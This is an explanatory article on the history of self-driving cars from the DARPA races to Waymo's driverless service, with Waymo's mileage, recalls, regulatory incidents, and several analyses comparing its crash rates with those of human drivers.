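# Self-driving cars from demonstration to deployment, and Waymo's driverless record

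## From the DARPA races to the first driverless taxis, 2004–2020

A self-driving car uses sensors and software in place of a human driver. The software locates the car, tracks nearby moving objects, predicts what they will do over the next few seconds, and steers and brakes accordingly. The technology's modern history starts with three contests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. On October 8, 2005, five robotic vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, according to the *Grand Challenge* entry in DARPA's timeline. On October 8, 2020, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, announced that members of the public near Phoenix, Arizona, could hail a car with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2020).

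Engineers grade driving automation on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within stated conditions, and no human has to supervise it or stand ready to help. Those conditions, called its operating domain, are the places, road types, weather and times of day for which its makers designed it. A Level 5 system would have no such limits. While a company is still developing its system, the car usually carries a safety driver, a trained person who watches the system and can take over.

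Whether that person is there greatly affects what a mile of driving proves. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) counted more than 20 million self-driving miles on public roads up to September 2020. Only 74,000 of them, fewer than 4 in every 1,000, were driverless.

### The three DARPA contests

DARPA wanted vehicles that could replace soldiers on dangerous jobs such as supply convoys. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could cover 142 miles from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set off on March 13. None finished, and the best got about 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014). *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) still counts the day as a technical success, because the leading vehicles held speeds that nobody had demonstrated before.

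The 2005 race attracted 195 teams. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize, finishing in 6 hours and 53 minutes at an average of about 19 miles per hour. Both desert races tested whether a machine could find and follow a path over rough ground, at speed, on a course that no team had driven beforehand. The rules guaranteed that nothing else on the course would move, so the cars did not have to predict the movements of other vehicles or people.

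The 2007 Urban Challenge, held on the streets of a former air base in Victorville, California, added traffic. Eleven finalists set out to drive 52 miles among one another and fifty human-driven cars, at up to 30 miles per hour. They had to follow California's traffic rules and merge, pass, park and take their turn at intersections. Six finished. Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University, came first, in just over four hours according to DARPA.

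Urmson led Boss's development. According to the team's account, three of the six finishers needed some human intervention. When Boss's normal planning failed, a recovery routine tried a series of alternative moves, each a little riskier than the last, until one worked. Boss used this routine 17 times in the final, or about once every three miles. The first move worked in 14 of those cases, and a spectator would probably have noticed nothing. But Boss twice misclassified an empty lane as blocked by traffic and made an unnecessary U-turn, and these errors added two miles to its drive on the closed course.

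The contest also left out much of ordinary driving. Urmson and colleagues note that it had no pedestrians, traffic lights, adversarial drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic. They add that nobody yet knew how to establish, before deployment, that a system this complex would behave as intended. They still thought the only questions left were when and where people could get such a car.

### Google's project

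Google co-founder Larry Page had watched the race that Stanford won, according to ABC7 News' *How Waymo went from secret Google project to dominant robotaxi company*. Google started its own project in early 2009, with a team that included Urmson and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin challenged the engineers to complete ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. The team completed the first by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). By October 2010, Google's eight cars had driven more than 1,000 miles without intervention and more than 140,000 with slight human help, the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported.

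In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in Firefly, a small Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo calls this the first fully self-driving ride on public roads. The car's top speed was 25 miles per hour, which ruled out most of the trips people want a taxi for.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, made the project a separate business, Waymo, in 2016. In 2017 Waymo invited Phoenix-area residents to try its converted Chrysler minivans and began testing some cars there without a safety driver. Its paid service, Waymo One, opened in late 2018 with a safety driver in every car, as New Atlas noted. From the summer of 2019 a few hundred selected customers could ride with no safety driver, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), though they had to sign nondisclosure agreements.

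Webb and colleagues put Waymo's whole Arizona service at 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in early 2020, with 5% to 10% of them driverless, or 50 to 200 a week. After the October announcement, all rides were driverless, partly because of the pandemic. Waymo was holding back its cars with human operators until it had fitted a barrier between the front and back seats.

### What company leaders had forecast

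Thrun's forecast was the best of the early ones. In October 2010 he put deployment more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010), and it took ten years.

Brin was more hopeful. On September 25, 2012, at the signing of California's law on testing self-driving cars, he said that "you can count on one hand" the years before people could experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012), which meant 2017 at the latest. He was partly right, since volunteers in Phoenix started riding in 2017, but they rode with a safety driver. The general public couldn't ride without one until 2020, eight years after his prediction.

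In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (Fehrenbacher, 2016, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*). In March 2019, Business Insider (2019) reported that no Tesla had yet done it. The following month, Musk told investors to expect more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 (CBS News, *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*).

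Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board, and offered the public rides without them from January 2026, according to 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*. By November 2026 the company had registered 1,507 driverless vehicles in Texas, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), which cautions that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* records that in 2019 Musk distinguished the technical hurdle from the regulatory one and expected Tesla to clear the first by the middle of 2020. Tesla was still putting monitors in its own cars five years after that date, so regulation explains little of the delay.

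Waymo's 2018 fleet plans were just as far from what happened, though the company hedged them. In March, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that it would build up to 20,000 electric I-PACE cars for Waymo in the first two years of production, enough for "a potential one million trips per day." That is 50 trips per car per day, or one every 29 minutes for 24 hours, with no time for charging. A plan for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans followed in May, when Waymo had received 600, Fortune (2018) reported. The I-PACEs were due to join the driverless fleet from 2020. In 2022 Waymo was still admitting San Francisco riders from a waitlist, and in 2023 it retired the minivans.

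Most of these forecasters had an interest in persuading investors, lawmakers or business partners, and a few famous misses are not a fair sample of expert opinion. Thrun, who worked inside the project and saw the same demonstrations, estimated fairly well how far the technology still had to go.

### Why a working demonstration was not a product

A driverless taxi service has to be much more reliable than a demonstration because it must work on every trip. At the 2012 signing, Brin said that Google's cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by a human, and that this was "not good enough." At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would have needed about 1,000 such interventions a year, with nobody in the driver's seat to make them.

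That gap consists mostly of rare situations. In 2012, Google's software handed control back to the human in construction zones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives later examples, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at the scene of a collision, or a vehicle cutting across three lanes of a freeway. Each is uncommon, but there are a great many kinds, and a driverless car has to respond sensibly the first time it encounters each one.

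Other road users pose a separate difficulty because they react to what the car does. In the 2007 qualifying rounds, many vehicles had the most trouble merging into and turning across moving traffic, where a car must judge a gap and then commit to it. In August 2018, Waymo's cars were still reportedly struggling with turns and with merging into heavy traffic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo to open its driverless ride-hailing service to the public in Arizona* (2020). Testing is also harder because the traffic in a recorded drive doesn't react when engineers replay it to new software. Waymo therefore relies on simulations in which the surrounding cars respond.

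Test driving alone can't establish when it is safe to remove the safety driver. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a self-driving system were equally dangerous, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−*n*/100 million), which falls below 5% only at around 300 million miles. A company would therefore need some 300 million miles without a death to say with 95% confidence that its system was safer than human drivers on this measure. When Waymo opened to the public, it had driven 20 million miles, nearly all with a safety driver on board.

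A safety driver also makes the evidence somewhat less useful, because a takeover hides what the car would have done. Waymo therefore simulated the seconds after each takeover as if the driver had not acted. Webb and colleagues describe how the company combined these simulations with closed-course tests, analysis of possible hazards, and backup brakes and steering in case a part failed. The final decision rested on engineering judgment about whether any unreasonable risk remained, which is a defensible but slow way to decide.

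Waymo also had to repeat the decision to remove the driver, because each decision covered one version of the system, on one type of vehicle, in one operating domain. Its staff first drove a new area by hand, then let the system drive with a safety driver, and only later considered removing the safety driver. The company also prepared detailed maps so that the system could focus on whatever had changed. By September 2020 Waymo had tested in more than 25 cities, but it opened driverless rides to the public in only one metropolitan area the following month.

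Regulation slowed progress in some states. California's 2012 law required a human at the wheel during tests, and the state issued its first testing licenses only in September 2014, more than two years after Nevada, according to Carscoops. Waymo was already running cars on public roads with the front seats empty by March 2018, but when it launched its paid service in Arizona later that year, it put a safety driver in every car, though the law did not require one. Regulation therefore helps explain why the first driverless service opened in Arizona rather than California, but much less why it opened in 2020.

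Cost probably affected the size of the fleet more than the date of the first ride. Fortune (2018) gave a starting price of $69,500 for an ordinary I-PACE, without self-driving equipment. As long as a safety driver sat in the car, the operator was paying for both an expensive self-driving vehicle and a human. Removing the driver still left the costs of charging, insurance, maintenance, parking and remote staff, which the finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai stressed to 刘. Alphabet could afford to lose money on a few hundred minivans, but losses on 20,000 cars would have been harder to sustain.

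A single crash could also end a company's program, which gave developers a reason to wait. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its trials in the US and Canada, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor halted them in the state, as GearBrain reported. Uber later resumed testing on a smaller scale, then sold its self-driving division in December 2020.

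A crash also set back Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that had already removed its safety drivers. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly over what the company had told regulators about the crash, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. Neither program recovered after its crash, though the crashes were not the only cause, since both programs were already losing a lot of money.

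### How long the delay was

The delay between demonstration and product depends on which events are counted. Starting from the 2005 race gives the longest delay, but the race is the weakest comparison because it involved no traffic. The 2015 Austin ride is more comparable to the 2020 service, since both used public roads with an empty driver's seat, and starting from it cuts the delay to five years. The 2020 service covered only one suburban area, so a stricter endpoint is 2024, when Waymo dropped its waitlists in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

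| Demonstration | Years to the Phoenix opening (2020) | Years to open service in San Francisco and Los Angeles (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Desert race, 2005 | 15 | 19 |
| Mock-city contest, 2007 | 13 | 17 |
| Google's ten 100-mile routes, 2010 | 10 | 14 |
| Driverless ride in Austin, 2015 | 5 | 9 |

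## Waymo's driverless miles since 2020

Waymo opened its driverless service in October 2020, but it did not complete its first million miles without a human driver in the car until January 2023. By the middle of 2026 it was driving a million such miles in less than two days. The company calls these rider-only miles, which is slightly misleading because the count includes miles driven without a passenger.

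A rider-only mile is stronger evidence than a mile driven with a safety driver or in simulation, because the car drove it on a real road with nobody on board to take over. Companies often quote larger totals that include these other miles. When Waymo announced the milestone in *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, it had also driven tens of millions of miles on public roads, nearly all with a safety driver, and tens of billions in simulation.

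Waymo drives far fewer miles with a paying passenger. It reports these miles to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service in the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the company drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and that 47.9% of them had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier. Cars drive empty on the way to a pickup or a charger, or while they wait for a request. Total mileage rose 18% between the two quarters, while the number of rides fell 3%. Multiplying rides by average trip length gives about 17.3 million passenger miles, about 5% more than in the second quarter.

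Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand during a weak July and August, that some cars may have been preparing for new territory, and that others may have been badly placed while freeway service was returning. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Empty miles are still driverless miles in real traffic, but in California they have recently made the taxi service appear to grow faster than it did.

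### How fast the total has grown

Waymo has published its running count of driverless miles in research papers and now updates it every quarter. The table gives the month in which each count ends. The last column shows the average number of miles added per month since the row above.

| Count ends | Rider-only miles (millions) | Added per month (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1 | – |
| October 2023 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
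| July 2024 | 25.3 | 2.0 |
| January 2025 | 56.7 | 5.2 |
| September 2025 | 127 | 8.8 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 14.6 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 16.6 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 16.9 |

Waymo's total driverless miles roughly doubled in the nine months to June 2026. But the first two quarters of 2026 each added about 50 million miles, and at that pace the total would take about 16 months to double again.

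Part of the first-quarter increase also came from a change in what Waymo counts. Its March total was the first to include Atlanta, and it added all 5.4 million miles the cars had driven there by then (Waymo, 2026). The other four areas added 43.7 million miles in the last quarter of 2025, 44.5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 47.5 million in the second. Growth in quarterly mileage in these established areas therefore nearly stopped over the winter and picked up a little in the spring. Waymo's weekly figures are consistent with this slow growth. The company reported "over 4 million miles" a week in a March 2026 post and "more than 4 million" in June.

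In late October, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported a newer but less precise figure of more than 300 million autonomous miles. If Waymo and California count miles the same way, the state's third-quarter mileage alone would have taken the earlier total past 300 million by the end of September. The new figure therefore doesn't show whether national growth has sped up.

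Waymo breaks the June total down into five areas. The number of cars in each comes from Bloomberg estimates, which Herger (2026) relayed in September in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*.

| Area | Rider-only miles through June 2026 (millions) | Estimated cars, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | more than 500 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | more than 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | more than 900 |
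| Austin | 21.1 | more than 300 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | more than 200 |

Phoenix leads because Waymo has run cars without a human driver there the longest, though it now has fewer than half as many cars there as in the Bay Area. The series covers only five areas and leaves out Miami, Nashville, Dallas and the other newer cities, where, by these estimates, about one in seven Waymo cars operates.

Even so, Waymo's share of American driving is tiny. People in the US drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or about 365 million an hour. Waymo's rider-only total through June 2026 equals about 45 minutes of driving at that rate.

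### Fleet, cities and rides

Waymo doesn't publish the exact size of its fleet, but its recall notices help estimate it. Two recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A recall in June had covered nearly 3,900.

Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing Semafor). To meet the first target, it would have to add about 3,500 cars in the last six weeks of the year, nearly six times as many as it added between the June and November recalls. The second target happens to match the number of I-PACEs in the 2018 plan with Jaguar Land Rover. Expansion is also expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of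 $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

In November 2026, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, put the number of Waymo's operating areas at 13, while Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, put it at 15. Waymo now opens new cities quickly. According to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, it began admitting riders in San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up. Six weeks later, Waymo let anyone there hail a car. In San Francisco, it had kept a waitlist until 2024, at least two years after it began admitting riders.

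The best data on rides comes from California, where Waymo gave a record 1.53 million in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. By Bloomberg's estimates, nearly 60% of its cars were in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, a rough guess at the national total is 600,000 rides a week. The headline of Herger's post suggests a much higher number, 4 million a month, or about 930,000 a week.

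Other robotaxi companies' records are harder to compare with Waymo's. Tesla also runs driverless taxis, but the large mileage totals it advertises come mostly from customers' cars with a human supervising. Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service in China, announces totals for fully driverless distance, the closest match to Waymo's count. Amazon's Zoox runs a much smaller service and has no comparable city-by-city mileage series. David Zuby, chief research officer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised Waymo for publishing its crashes and mileage in detail and said he hoped other companies would do the same.

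### Remote assistance

A rider-only car can still get help from a person. In remote assistance, the car contacts a worker elsewhere when it encounters a confusing situation. The worker answers a question or suggests a path, but the automated system still does the driving. Waymo classes the system as Level 4 because nobody has to watch the car continuously.

Hubbard counted 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a car in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four per 100 rides, or about one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but if the rate stays flat, Waymo's need for remote help will rise in proportion to its mileage, including miles driven without passengers.

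Remote help can also introduce mistakes. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle there to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

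The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The car had stopped correctly and asked the right question, and it broke the law only after a human gave it the wrong answer. Better detection of school buses would not by itself prevent that kind of error, unless the software also kept the car stopped when its own sensors contradicted the answer.

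### The school-bus recall

The Austin case was one of many. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had opened an investigation in October 2025 into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

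Waymo responded with a recall, which for a robotaxi company usually means a formal safety notice followed by a software update. The cars don't have to go back to a garage. The company said it had finished updating all affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, and it filed the recall for 3,067 of them on December 10. The Austin car passed the bus eight weeks after the update.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after the software update. The update may still have had some effect, because the fleet also drove far more miles afterwards. A fair test would compare violations per school bus encountered before and after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted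 Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, a later change may have helped, though schools were on summer break for part of that period and police do not catch every violation.

### Off the freeways, twice

Waymo's operating domain can shrink as well as grow. In April and May 2026, some of its cars in Phoenix and the Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. Waymo took its cars off freeways and in June recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It began restoring freeway service at the end of July, after more than two months. Rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, and Hubbard thinks the freeway halt may explain the drop.

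Waymo was still expanding in late October, adding nearly 250 square miles of service across five metropolitan areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But its cars were entering closed freeway lanes again. The company's recall documents list eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 10, according to Rivers, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

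On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety." KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that the ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problem. The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide within days. It had been offering freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

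Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

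The other recall covered the closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no lasting fix, so it kept its cars off freeways as a temporary remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but they put road workers at risk. In 2012 Google's software could leave construction zones to the human at the wheel, but in 2026 Waymo's cars had no human driver. Waymo was still working on a lasting fix in late November.

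## How Waymo's crash rates compare with those of human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driving and had been in about 182 crashes with a reported injury. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,023 such crashes over the same distance. Waymo's crash count comes from reports that the company must file. The estimate for human drivers comes from a human benchmark, an estimate of how often people crash in comparable places, which is much harder to get right.

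### How to build a human benchmark

Human crash rates vary greatly by location. Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco it serves and 1.95 in Phoenix. Compared with a national average, the same robotaxi could look dangerous in San Francisco and safe in Phoenix. Waymo therefore calculates its human benchmarks from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

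The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records only its own cars' miles, so the rate per driver is the fair comparison. Counting vehicles instead of crashes raises the 2022 benchmark from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles, based on crashes recorded by American police.

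Human drivers also report a far smaller share of their crashes than robotaxi companies do. NHTSA estimates that 60% of their property-damage crashes and 32% of their injury crashes are never reported to police. Robotaxi companies must report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, which until June 2025 covered almost any physical contact. The database includes a report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

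Analysts can account for unreported human crashes either by adding an estimate of them or by excluding minor robotaxi crashes. For injury crashes, Waymo adds an estimate. Assuming that 32% go unreported, it divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark by 47%.

### Waymo's own analysis

The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers on the first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Waymo now applies it to each quarter's total and, through June 2026, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, or 82% fewer. The count includes crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault. A 2024 paper on the first 7.1 million miles reported 80% fewer, so the advantage held as the mileage grew nearly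 fortyfold.

The 32% correction is easy to criticize because it is a national estimate and reporting habits vary between cities. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo also finds 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, a comparison that uses no such correction.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected from the human benchmark, and seven injury crashes involving pedestrians, 93% fewer than expected. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169, and these make up nearly half of its total. A plausible reason for the difference is that a car can avoid most intersection crashes by obeying signals and watching cross traffic, but can do little about a driver behind who fails to brake.

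Waymo's most impressive figure, 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, is also one of its least precise, because it is based on about three Waymo crashes against 58 expected from the human benchmark over the same distance. If chance alone affects the count, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. The true reduction could therefore be between about 85% and 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

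### The Insurance Institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead removed the trivial robotaxi crashes. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US auto insurers fund. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 and reduced them to 977 separate incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or were not real crashes.

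The three authors read the company's description of each of the 736 remaining crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Two of the three had to agree. The authors ignored damage to a robotaxi's exposed sensors, which can make a light bump very expensive.

In about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that passed this test. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years.

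Without the filter, the sample would have contained 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, and Waymo would have looked far worse than human drivers. Deciding which crashes were reportable is subjective, but the authors would have had to find about 203, more than three times as many as they did, for Waymo to match the human rate. They also included 39 crashes that they had marked "maybe," which counted against Waymo. Without them, Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate.

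Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied widely by city. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but that figure is based on two crashes in 0.56 million miles. It is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a tenth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

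Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, compared with 35% in the IIHS analysis. Most of the difference comes from the benchmark and the types of crashes counted. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, though Waymo was then driving mainly in San Francisco, which is denser. IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, its San Francisco figures show a 76% reduction.

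IIHS puts the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains about 40% of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting by neighborhood, which is reasonable in principle but has a very large effect here. Waymo's conclusion doesn't depend on the weighting, though. Its cars' rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is about half of IIHS's human figure, even though it includes minor injuries that many people would never report.

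Across all cities, the two analyses almost agree on injuries, at 81% and 82% fewer.

### Insurance claims

The crash rates in both analyses include crashes regardless of who was responsible. The IIHS researchers judged responsibility separately and thought that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of its 64 crashes, but they had to rely on the company's own descriptions. Insurance claims offer another way to measure responsibility. A third-party liability claim is a demand that a driver's or operator's insurer pay for harm to someone else. If a human driver runs into the back of a stopped Waymo, the claim normally goes to the human's insurer, so the crash adds to Waymo's crash rate but usually not to its claim rate.

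Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, has worked with Waymo on two studies comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers. The first covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo had no injury claims. At a rate of 1.11 per million miles, human drivers would have about four over the same distance, and the chance of their having none would be about 1.5%. Waymo had 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, 76% below the human rate of 3.26.

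Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, against 78 and 26 expected for the average human driver. The expected figures were 63 and 21 for drivers of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, which often have automatic braking and other aids. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than expected for drivers of these newer cars.

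The table compares the three methods. Rates are per million miles, and the ranges account for random variation in Waymo's counts but not for errors in the benchmarks.

| Analysis | What it counts | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | Injury crashes | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | Serious-injury or fatal crashes | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
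| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24 | Police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Swiss Re with Waymo, 25.3 million miles | Property-damage claims | 0.36 | 3.08 | 88% (78–95%) |
| Swiss Re with Waymo, 25.3 million miles | Injury claims | 0.08 | 1.03 | 92% (72–99%) |

Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure. Both injury claims were still open when the second study appeared, and people can file claims long after a crash. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that insurers sometimes pay for reasons other than responsibility. Gode also co-wrote the study, so it was not an outside audit.

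Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, pointed to another weakness in the first study. Insurers know how many claims their customers make, but Swiss Re had to estimate how far those customers drove, and an error in that estimate would directly change the human claims rate. However, the difference in the larger study would disappear only if Swiss Re had underestimated human mileage about ninefold for property damage and thirteenfold for injuries, which is hard to believe.

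### Other objections

All three methods use mileage and crash reports that come from Waymo. The company has legal reasons to file the reports properly, since NHTSA can investigate omissions, but it has more freedom in how it describes a crash. It also publishes the identifiers of the reports it uses so that others can repeat its analysis.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read the crash descriptions that robotaxi companies file. The model identified the automated car as the one that struck the other party in only seven of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it had. This is a good reason to distrust judgments of blame based on the descriptions, so Jang used the recorded points of contact to study rear-end crashes. Across all companies, automated cars struck another vehicle only about once for every eight times that one struck them,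 whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often.

Another complaint is that average drivers are too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from how people actually drive, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. A stricter standard would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Even if impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all human injury crashes while driving almost no miles, removing them would leave a benchmark of about 1.9, nearly three times Waymo's rate.

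Professional drivers are another possible standard. Chen and Shladover compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco, using data up to August 2023. They found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers and Cruise's crashed more often, but considered the samples too small to be conclusive.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows why the standard matters. On the morning of January 23, 2026, a 9-year-old got out of a car waiting in line near an elementary school and hurried across the street from between two vehicles. An empty Waymo car traveling at 17 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour school zone braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

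The car was driving well below the speed limit, and many human drivers would have been going faster. But a careful driver might have slowed further beside a line of cars dropping off children. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary report in March, and NHTSA had opened its own inquiry.

Waymo's results also cover a limited range of driving conditions. Its established cities get little snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways. Removing both from the benchmark keeps the comparison fair, but the results don't show how the cars would do in a blizzard or at 70 miles per hour. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because it has no hourly data on human mileage. Among the crashes that IIHS counted, 41% of Waymo's happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers', so Waymo may well do a larger share of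 its driving at night.

Waymo's injury rate is lower partly because some of its cars are empty when they crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often robotaxi and human crashes cause an injury. It doesn't explain the difference in how often they crash. It also doesn't explain the reduction in airbag crashes, which is as large as the reduction in injury crashes, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

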